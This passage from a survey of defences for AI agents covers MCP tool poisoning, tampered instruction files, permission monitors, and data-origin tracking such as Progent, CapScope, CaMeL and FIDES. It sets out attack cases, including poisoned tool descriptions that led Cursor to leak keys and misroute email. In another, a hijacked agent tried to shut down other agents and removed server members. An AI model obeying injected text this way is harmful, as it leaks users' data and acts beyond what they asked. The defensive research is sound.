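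Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrated the consequences with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private login key, and to pass their contents to the tool as a "sidenote". The coding agent Cursor did so. It asked the user to confirm the call, but its confirmation window did not show the full contents.

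In a second demonstration, Cursor was connected to both a trusted email tool and the malicious one. The malicious tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a particular address, and Cursor sent them there even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the model to call the malicious tool. Invariant Labs also pointed out that an operator can show a harmless description at installation and change it after the user approves it, which security researchers call a "rug pull".

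The standard gives clients no built-in way to notice such a change, as *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which works in four steps:

1. A reviewer reads the complete definition of each tool, including the descriptions inside the schema.
2. Software computes a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and stores it.
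3. Each time the agent loads the tool, the software computes the hash again and compares the two.
4. If they differ, the software blocks the tool until someone has reviewed the new version.

MCP-Scan, a scanner described in the survey of MCP defences *MCP-DPT* (2026), already enforces pinning. Agent frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents, don't appear to do so yet. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined eleven frameworks and, for comparison, a direct connection to a model. None of the frameworks checked the content of tool descriptions or compared successive versions. Across 18 models and 45 scenarios, 22.9% of the attacks led to a harmful tool call, with rates ranging from 0.4% for the most resistant model to 49.7% for the least. Eight of the frameworks and the direct connection all had rates between 23% and 26%, which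 suggests that those frameworks added almost no protection of their own.

Pydantic AI was an exception, with a rate of 16.6%. The framework refuses to load two tools with the same name, and this rule happened to help. Fourteen of the scenarios used a malicious tool that copied a legitimate tool's name, and the framework rejected nearly all of those before calling a model. An attacker can avoid the rule by picking a new name. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

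Pinning blocks changes made to a tool definition after approval, whether by the server's operator or by someone who breaks into the server. It doesn't help if the definition was malicious from the start and the reviewer missed it. It also doesn't cover the results a tool returns, which differ from call to call and can contain injected text. A server can also change its behaviour without changing its description, for instance by loading new code from another site.

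A digital signature has a similar limit. It shows who published a tool, so it excludes impostors, but not what the tool does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed text-recognition tool that did its job but also kept documents from earlier calls. The tool then added them to a later request to a destination the policy allowed. The leak worked in every trial, despite a defence that restricted where the tool could connect.

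Kearns's redesign gives each agent a list of permitted tools, which blocks any new tool that a compromised server adds. It does not include pinning, so it would not detect a changed description for a tool already on the list.

### Protecting the files that hold an agent's instructions

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's personality, operating rules and notes about its user in text files. OpenClaw adds these files to the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. This is convenient for an assistant that learns its user's preferences, but one successful injection can rewrite the rules for every later session.

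An attacker may not need to change the file itself if it links to a document the attacker can edit. In another case study, a researcher who did not own the agent persuaded it to write a "constitution" with him for managing a chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document stayed on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it. He later added "holidays" on which the agent had to behave in certain ways, and a list of banned members. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent the link to another agent without anyone asking it to.

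A stricter setup separates instructions from memory. The agent's account can read the files that hold its operating rules but can't change them, and a second person reviews every edit before the software loads the new version. If the rules draw on an outside document, the reviewer saves a copy of the approved text so that later edits to the original have no effect. Maiti's agents, for example, have five rules telling them to resist injection in a file called AGENTS.md, which an OpenClaw agent can edit by default. Unless that default is changed, an injection that gets past the rules once could make the agent delete them.

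Instruction files that arrive with the project are a further problem for coding agents. Some agents automatically load a project's AGENTS.md, which any contributor may be able to change. Bouras and colleagues trust only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings, and treat everything from the project as untrusted. They also cite CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), a flaw in Cursor that let an injection create a new MCP configuration file and then run the attacker's code. Preventing an agent from writing its own configuration closes that route.

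These protections stop contributors and injected text from changing the permanent rules directly, but someone could still get a bad edit past the reviewer. Memory is harder to protect because it is only useful if the agent can write to it. A system can keep a separate memory for each user, so that one person's text cannot carry over into another's session. It can also record which conversation produced each note. Neither measure stops someone from planting a note that affects their own later sessions, or the sessions of a user whose documents they can write to.

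### Writers the system has to admit

A hospital can't exclude patients and outside clinicians from the record, because their words are part of the evidence, but it can restrict the form those words take. A pulse field that accepts only a number can't hold an instruction, and a coded list of allergies leaves very little room for one. Medical histories and referral letters need free text, though, and Kearns points out that an attacker can reach such fields through a staff account, a connected system or a compromised account.

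Users also bring in hostile text themselves. A clinician may copy an email into the chat and ask for a summary. This is an ordinary message from a genuine account, so checks on senders don't stop it. A separate upload box would let the system record the email as outside material, but only if clinicians use it. Compromised accounts also pass the checks on senders, and in those cases the log of writes helps mainly with cleanup.

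That leaves mistakes about which text to trust. Software usually attaches a trust label where text enters, and later controls use that label to decide whether to allow an action. A label based only on the last sender would mark a hostile email as trusted if a colleague forwarded it. Maiti avoids this by labelling forwarded messages, display names, chat history and tool output as untrusted, even when the sender's identity is certain.

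Before a coding agent opens any project files, the permission system that Bouras and colleagues built decides what the agent may do, so the files' contents can't influence the decision. A model makes that decision from the user's request and the names of the project's files. Anyone who can add a file to the project can therefore put text in front of the model by choosing the file's name, and Bouras and colleagues did not test injections in file names.

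## Limiting which tools an agent may call

A hospital has to read its patients' letters, so some injected text will reach the model however carefully the hospital checks its sources. The software around the model can still block the resulting tool calls.

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. Many agents get far more. Bouras and colleagues describe coding agents with "ambient authority", meaning the agents can act on any file they can name, using all the rights of the developer who started them. An injection can misuse those rights just by making the model name a different file.

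### Checking one tool call

A reference monitor enforces least privilege by checking every access against a policy. The idea goes back to J. P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Anderson required the monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify, and Narisetty and colleagues apply these three requirements to agents.

"Always invoked" means that every tool call has to pass through the monitor. The monitor has to be able to block a call before it runs, so a program that only logs calls doesn't qualify. To be tamper-proof, the monitor has to keep its rules where neither the model nor any tool can edit them. It also has to be small enough for people to read and test all of it, which rules out using a language model as the monitor.

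Suppose a clinician asks the hospital assistant to draft a note about patient 7731 from a referral letter. A policy for that task could be as short as this:

```
user:  clinician 1042
task:  draft a note from letter 5520

allow  read_letter   when letter_id = 5520
allow  read_record   when patient_id = 7731
allow  save_note     when patient_id = 7731 and status = "draft"
block  everything else
```

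A hidden line in the letter persuades the model to open the record of another patient, number 7732. The check then runs as follows:

1. The model outputs a tool call with the name `read_record` and the argument 7732. The agent's software passes it to the monitor instead of running it.
2. The monitor identifies the user from the login session, because a hijacked model could supply any name. It confirms that clinician 1042 may use the record system.
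3. It finds the rules for `read_record`. If there were none, it would block the call at this point.
4. It compares the argument with the rule. Since 7732 is not 7731, no rule allows the call, and the monitor blocks it.
5. The software tells the model that the call was refused, and the model can go on with the note.

Clinician 1042 may well be entitled to open both records, in which case a check on identity alone would have let the call through. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The record system should still check the clinician's own rights, in case the policy names a patient whose record the clinician is not entitled to open.

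The arguments in a tool call matter as much as the tool's name. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared its permission system with a simpler filter that removes unneeded tools before the agent starts. The filter doesn't check arguments, so it must either remove a tool or allow every use of it. It blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through.

### Fixed, generated and updated permissions

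With fixed permissions, a developer or administrator writes one policy that applies to every task. People can review such a policy thoroughly, and no injected text can influence it. But it has to allow everything that any of the agent's tasks might need. For example, if an assistant also books appointments as a separate task, a fixed policy leaves the booking tool available while it reads referral letters.

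In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose Conseca, a system that generates a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, and context that the developer has chosen to trust, but no email bodies or file contents. It writes a rule for each tool and a short reason for each rule, which a person can inspect. Ordinary software then enforces the rules.

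In one example, Alice asks an agent to find her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, to a work address, with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy also blocks the email deletion tool, with the stated reason that the task doesn't involve deleting email.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks on a Linux computer. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that blocked only deletion. With a fixed policy that blocked every change, it completed none, since all the tasks involved writing something. To test security, they planted an email asking for messages about urgent vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. With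 Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This demonstration used one planted email, so it gives no attack success rate.

The main weakness of a policy written in advance is that its author can't always know which tools a job needs. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, the author can't choose the right tools without reading the email, so the policy will either allow too many tools or keep the agent from doing the job.

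Progent handles such tasks by updating the rules during the run. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that account.

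The second update removes permissions and is safe to apply automatically. The first adds some, which is also what an attacker would want. Progent tells them apart with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If A(P) is the set of calls the current policy allows and A(P′) the set the proposed policy allows, the solver tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

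It looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If it finds one, the update needs approval; otherwise, the update takes effect immediately. Shi and colleagues prove that an agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval, a property they call monotonic confinement.

The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Permissions to post Alice's summary and to forward the whole inbox to a stranger are both expansions, and both requests come from the text of an email. An administrator can set Progent to reject all expansions, accept all of them, or ask a person. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests were expansions, so asking a person would not mean constant interruptions.

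A simpler arrangement may be enough for the hospital assistant: a person writes the sample policy once as a template, and the server fills in the letter and patient numbers from the screen the clinician has open. Each task then gets its own permissions without a language model generating them. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that existing access controls may suit agents with a limited purpose. Generated policies are more useful for general assistants, whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

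### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the office simulation AgentDojo. Its 97 user tasks fall into four suites: banking, Slack, travel, and a "workspace" of email, calendars and files. Testers pair these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept utility about the same. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

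The 1.0% result tests the solver less directly than it seems to. Shi and colleagues set Progent to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. Whether a malicious call got onto the list depended on whether the injection misled the policy-writing model, which makes this part of Progent a model-level defence. The result with updates switched off is better evidence for permissions as an infrastructure control, because Progent then wrote its policy from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrived. In that setting, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

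No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it. But the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never, for example, approve a payment tool without limits on the recipient, so a tired clinician might not do as well.

Permissions also helped models that already resisted injection. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

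Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the model that updates the policy, including text telling it to allow all tools. These raised the success rate only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently tested the same weak point. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the policies. Their injection described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised. They used eight user tasks from each of three suites, with all the injections for those suites, and averaged the results over three runs. They measured utility while the agent was under attack.

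| Suite | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In the banking suite, Progent stopped nine in ten of the successful attacks without reducing utility. In the Slack suite, it stopped about four in five, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. In the workspace suite, the agent read the injections but ignored them even without a defence, so there were no successful attacks for Progent to stop, yet it still halved utility. Without the workspace suite, the mean attack success rate falls from 38.7% to 6.4%, about the same proportional reduction as across all three suites.

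The agent with Progent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model has to write the first policy and then consider updating it after tool calls. Some of the lost utility may come from using such a small model to write policies. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test a stronger policy writer with the same agent, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. The 2.6% may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and did not try automated optimisation or an attack that uses only permitted calls. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents. It is a useful independent repetition of Shi and colleagues' result,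 but its tests were much less demanding than those in which adaptive attackers broke twelve model-level defences.

### Separate permissions for each agent

Many coding systems divide a job among several agents. One may run the project's tests while another edits the code. If they share a policy, it has to allow every tool that any of them needs, so the agent that runs the tests can also edit code.

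Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which gives each agent its own permissions. Each permission, or capability, combines a type of action (read, write or execute) with a scope, such as a folder or a particular command. A language model first uses the request and the file names to propose permissions for the whole job. Ordinary software then checks the proposal and sets it as a fixed limit. When the coordinating agent delegates a step, it requests permissions for the agent that will do it, and CapScope drops any that exceed the limit. CapScope then checks every tool call against the calling agent's permissions.

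Suppose a developer asks for a repair to a login module. The test runner needs to read and run the tests, and the patcher needs to write to the source folder. An attacker has altered a test so that its output includes an official-looking notice with instructions to add a new signing key to a source file. The attacker knows the key and could use it to forge logins. If the runner and patcher share a policy, it allows the edit because the repair requires writing to the same folder. With CapScope, the runner still sees the notice, but its attempt to add the key fails because it has no write permission.

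Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repair tasks. They planted injections in five places, including README files and test output, and ran each combination three times with the model qwen3.5-flash, for 75 runs per arrangement.

| Permissions | Repairs completed | Attack executed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72 of 75 | 47 of 75 | 145 s |
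| One fixed policy for all tasks and agents | 70 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 68 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 68 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 316 s |

A repair counts as completed if the run finishes in time and the project's tests pass at the end. An attack counts as executed if the run leaves behind a marker that only the malicious action creates. A single run can count in both columns. The last column shows the average time from start to finish.

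The fixed policy made almost no difference because it blocked familiar dangers, such as deleting whole folders or reading password files, while the injected instructions were for ordinary actions inside the project. A policy written for the task prevented some of these actions, and separating the agents' permissions prevented most of the rest. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the malicious action in 34 of the 75 runs.

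All three remaining attacks came through AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file. An injection there can influence how the coordinating agent describes a step and which permissions it requests. CapScope can't correct this if the request is within the ceiling. CapScope also granted some permissions that were broader than necessary, such as access to a whole folder when one file would have been enough.

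CapScope's longer runs were partly due to agents repeating a blocked call instead of moving on. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the mean. The median was 208 seconds. Seven repairs failed, only two of them because the first step had left out a permission the patcher needed. In two others, the runner worked out the right edit but the system didn't pass it to the patcher. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time.

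The test probably favours CapScope somewhat, because none of the malicious actions was needed for the repair. The patcher would have had permission to follow an injected instruction to put a flaw in the file it was fixing. Five small repairs are also weak evidence about large projects, where a ceiling written from a list of file names is more likely to omit something.

### Dangerous combinations of tools

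A tool that is harmless alone can become dangerous when combined with others. For example, an agent that can read private records can't leak them if it has no way to send them anywhere. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users who connect their own tools never to combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication.

A single product can combine all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, through which an agent could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private projects, and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). An email tool may also supply all three, since strangers can write to the inbox. More often, users create the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers. No supplier can then prevent it, because none controls the whole set.

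Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes any change of state. A hospital assistant that reads outside letters and can delete an allergy from a record, but can't send anything out, does not meet Willison's trifecta. It has all three of Meta's properties, though, so it needs supervision.

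Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

| Properties kept | Example | How the design limits the third |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that knows the user's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources |
| A and C | Research agent that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logged-in sessions |
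| B and C | Coding agent with access to production systems | The software filters all incoming data by author |

An agent can also switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session. It might browse the web and then access internal systems, provided the software permanently disables outside communication before the switch. A reference monitor can enforce this by removing the communication tools when the agent first requests internal data.

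Willison (2025) largely favours Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*, but objects that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. A booking assistant that sees only free and occupied slots could follow an injected message and fill a clinic's whole week. The rule would cover this case only if the clinic counted its calendar as a sensitive system, and property B leaves that open. Willison notes that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

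Meta also counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" that its rule doesn't address. But in a hospital, a misleading summary could be as serious as a stolen record.

Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. That is a reasonable use, because anyone can apply the rule to a list of tools in a few minutes, before writing any permissions. The permissions are still needed, since an agent with only two of the properties may have far more access than its task requires.

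### Harm within the rules

Even the narrow sample policy permits some attacks. It allows the assistant to save a draft about patient 7731, and an attacker can use the hidden line to request a false dose in that draft. The monitor runs the call because the tool, the patient and the user are all correct. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need no more than the task's own permissions. For this reason, they removed two travel injections from their AgentDojo test that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Their 1.0% figure therefore does not measure attacks of this kind.

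A series of individually permitted calls can also cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that Conseca judges each action separately, so it might allow one email after another until an inbox is full. A rule about sequences would have to track earlier calls, which they leave for future work.

Lists of approved commands are also limited, because a command can do more than its name suggests. CapScope may let an agent run `pytest`, which tests Python code by executing the project's own files. If an attacker has altered those files, the approved command runs the attacker's code. CapScope also lets agents use search commands such as `grep`, which may read files outside the folders the agent has permission to read. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend isolating the whole process as well. Progent also has a gap when it runs as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, because any tools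 built into the agent bypass it.

The policy itself may be wrong. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample policy for Alice, the rule for recipients searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the address. It would accept an address ending in "@work.com.example.net", which belongs to whoever owns example.net. The mail in their prototype never left one computer, so the mistake did no harm there. A reviewer could easily miss it, though, especially next to the correct written explanation that the recipient must be a work contact.

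When a language model writes the policy, an attacker may also try to mislead that model. Conseca's policy writer, like CapScope's, sees file names, and in the prototype it also sees email addresses, which Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge are long enough to hold an instruction. Progent has to show its policy writer the results of tool calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile results may cause Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. Nothing would then stop the change if approval is automatic, but if a person has to approve it, the attacker must fool that person too.

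None of these systems records where an argument came from. If the sample policy allowed the assistant to write to any practice in the region, the monitor could confirm that an address was on the list, but not whether it came from the clinician or the hidden line. CaMeL and other systems that track the origin of data are designed to make that distinction.

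## Tracking where data came from before allowing an action

Suppose the hospital assistant is replying to a referring practice, and the hidden line in the letter supplies the address of another approved practice, where the attacker works. A list of permitted recipients would let the message through. Software can catch the switch only if it records where the address came from and keeps that record until the assistant uses the address.

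Many tasks need values that come from outside text, so a system can't simply block them all. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only from a search result. If the same result also asks for a copy to go to an outside address, the agent has to use the identifier to complete the user's request but ignore the address, because sending a copy there would be a new task that the user didn't request.

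### Labels and Biba's rule

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and works out the label of anything made from it. Most systems for agents use an integrity label, for how far to trust the data, and a confidentiality label, for who may see it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and either public (L, for low confidentiality) or secret (H, for high). When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label:

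T ⊔ U = U

L ⊔ H = H

A summary based on a clinician's request and an outside letter is untrusted because the letter is untrusted, and a message based on a public guideline and a patient's record is secret because the record is secret.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer confidentiality label that lists the people who may read the data. When data with different labels is combined, the result may go only to people on every list. For example, if the ward team and the family doctor may read a record, but only the ward team may read a lab report, a message based on both may go only to the ward team.

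K. J. Biba published a rule for protecting integrity in 1977. A program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its current level. Narisetty and colleagues apply this rule to agents. Once a model has read untrusted text, it may no longer authorise a high-integrity action, such as changing a recorded allergy or sending a record. This applies whether or not the text contained an injection, so the monitor only has to track whether the model read the text, not interpret it.

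### An agent that loses its network tool

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, works through a small case. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent also has a tool called Fetch, which opens web pages, although the summary doesn't need it. The run goes as follows:

1. The agent looks up Alice's private account number.
2. It reads the email, which contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address.
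3. The model follows the instruction and outputs a call to Fetch instead of writing the summary.
4. The monitor checks whether the agent still has Fetch. It does, so the call goes through, and the attacker's server receives the number.

In the safer version, the monitor removes Fetch at step 2, as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this removal a fence. The model may still output the Fetch call at step 3, but the monitor blocks it, and the agent goes on to write the summary. The agent would also be safe if it had only the inbox or only Fetch from the start, since the leak needs both.

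The paper proves that a fence works for any task plan, not just this one. Its definition of security compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of possible secrets, such as two account numbers, that the attacker can tell apart from what they receive. The real agent is relatively secure if

Leaks(real agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference agent)

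This definition allows disclosures that are part of the agent's job. Suppose Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker uses an injection to get the calendar, that is not a leak, because the attacker could have gotten it with an ordinary meeting request. If the attacker also gets a password reset code, that is a leak, because the agent would not normally send one to someone requesting a meeting.

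This comparison can be too permissive. Suppose the normal task tells an attacker whether a guess at a secret is right. The system would then count as secure even if an injection disclosed the whole secret, because the attacker could already have told any two secrets apart with the right guess. Dongol therefore adds a stricter definition, which the fence also satisfies.

The main theorem says that an agent is relatively secure if the monitor removes every tool an injection can call at the first untrusted read and never gives those tools back. It holds whichever pieces of text the model mistakes for instructions. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified it, along with verdicts on 25 example agents. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

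- Trusted software fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and then carries it out.
- Every read and every tool call goes through the monitor.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the system treats as trusted.
- Tools return no data from the attacker, which rules out a search engine that the attacker runs.
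- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing or any refused calls.

The theorem also covers only leaks. It doesn't cover an injection that deletes an allergy record, because the deletion discloses nothing, although removing the deletion tool would block this injection in the same way.

The agent has to restrict its tools before it first reads untrusted data. In one of Dongol's variants, the agent locks its sending tool after reading the email but before looking up a new secret. An injected call can still run before the lock and send something the agent has stored from an earlier session. The agent can safely get its tools back for the next email only in a fresh session, because otherwise the old email is still in the model's input.

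A fence doesn't hinder a hospital assistant that only summarises. But if the clinician wants to reply after the assistant has read the letter, the fence has removed the tool needed to do so. The definition doesn't include this loss because the reference agent loses the same tool, so a monitor that refused every call would count as perfectly secure.

### Keeping the text away from the model that acts

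An agent can keep its tools if the model that chooses the actions never reads the untrusted text. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes data between them.

The quarantined model might extract a date from a letter. The orchestrator stores the date as a variable, and the privileged model receives only the variable's name. When the privileged model outputs a tool call that uses the name, the orchestrator inserts the date. A hidden instruction in the letter can make the quarantined model return a false date, but the instruction never reaches the privileged model, which has access to the tools.

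*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes this pattern as one of six. All six limit the tasks an agent can attempt, aiming to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it separates text from actions | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing the model does |
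| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside text only through variables | The values of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software then runs | The values the program handles |
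| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The query or action chosen before the removal |

Context minimisation addresses hostile text in the user's own message, including instructions the user pasted in without noticing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to two example medical chatbots, one for medication leaflets and one for diagnosis.

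The map-reduce pattern limits what a malicious file can do by restricting the answers a model can give after reading it. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model instance reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An injected instruction can still cause a malicious file to be included in the email, but the attacker could have done that anyway by planting a real invoice.

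None of these patterns controls where private data goes unless the designer adds a check for it. In Dongol's version of the dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model can see the user's private notes as well as the attacker's email. An injection makes the model quote the notes in its answer, and the agent then sends that answer to the attacker using only the tool calls in the plan.

### Labelling each value

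CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, closes that gap by combining a program written in advance with labels on the program's data. A model writes the program from the user's request, before it sees any outside text. For the hospital's reply to a referring practice, the program might look like this:

```
letter  = read_letter(5520)
reply   = quarantined_model("draft a reply", letter)
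address = directory_lookup(practice_id)
send_message(reply, address)
```

The server supplies `practice_id` from the account that sent the letter. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags each value with its source and the people who may read it. `letter` is tagged as untrusted, and `reply` inherits that tag. `address` is trusted because it comes from the hospital's directory. Before `send_message` runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which could require a trusted address and a recipient who may read everything in the message. The hidden line can change the wording of the reply, but not who receives it. If the program had copied the address from the letter, the interpreter would have blocked the message under that policy.

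Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it aims to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The tags can also block legitimate messages. Dongol modelled an agent that refuses to send any private value to an outsider. The agent was secure regardless of how the quarantined model behaved, but it refused to send the legitimate reply as well as the malicious ones.

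FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model sees one result and then chooses the next step, so it doesn't need the whole program in advance. It labels every message, tool call and tool result for integrity and confidentiality. If a result would make the model's context untrusted or more secret, FIDES can store it in a variable instead of showing it to the model. The context then keeps its label, and the agent may still call tools that require that label.

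Sometimes the model needs information from a variable before it can continue. FIDES then queries a quarantined model, whose output has to fit a fixed format such as yes or no. The policy can treat an answer in a narrow format more leniently than free text, since a yes or no can't contain an instruction. Before any consequential tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against the rules and blocks the call if the labels violate them. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a malicious email contains an instruction to forward the user's top message to a stranger. Any context that includes the email becomes untrusted, so the engine blocks the agent from sending mail outside the organisation.

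With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, practical attacks worked against every planner tested, including FIDES. The protection therefore comes from the checks, not from hiding data, which mainly preserves the agent's usefulness. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery made it 6.3% worse than the basic planner.

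### Letting outside text suggest actions

CaMeL and FIDES work best when the agent can choose its actions without reading outside text. SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, is instead designed for cases where the model reads everything and outside text may influence the actions it proposes. SARA requires separate grounds for allowing a proposed action.

It first turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, the objects they may apply to, and any values the user supplied. A second model, the probe, reads each tool result in isolation and notes any action the text is urging, down to the arguments. It doesn't judge whether the text is malicious. An address in a list of contacts is plain data to the probe, while the same address in a request to forward a report goes on record as a suggested recipient. Once the probe has recorded such a suggestion,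 every later call with real side effects has to pass three tests:

- The operation and its target fall within the contract.
- Earlier calls that SARA allowed, and that succeeded, produced whatever this call depends on.
- Each argument has support from the user, from those earlier calls, or from a harmless default.

A suggested value keeps the record of where it came from. If the attacker's address later turns up in an ordinary contact search, it is still not acceptable as a recipient unless the user's request makes it so.

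The researchers tested SARA and CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which later steps depend more on what the agent finds in earlier ones. Utility in this table is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model and benchmark | Utility: none / CaMeL / SARA | ASR: none / CaMeL / SARA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 72.5% / 40.9% / 66.7% | 15.8% / 0.11% / 0.06% |
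| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 65.0% / 25.3% / 56.0% | 16.1% / 0.12% / 0.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 87.7% / 71.7% / 81.2% | 33.3% / 0.28% / 0.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79.0% / 49.4% / 67.1% | 30.9% / 0.21% / 0.63% |

CaMeL lost between 16 and 40 percentage points of utility here, far more than the seven points (from 84% to 77%) in its own evaluation, which used OpenAI's more capable o3. Some of the difference is probably due to the small models in this test, since writing a correct program in advance is harder than choosing one step at a time. The larger losses on AgentDyn are consistent with CaMeL's known weakness on tasks whose steps can't all be planned in advance.

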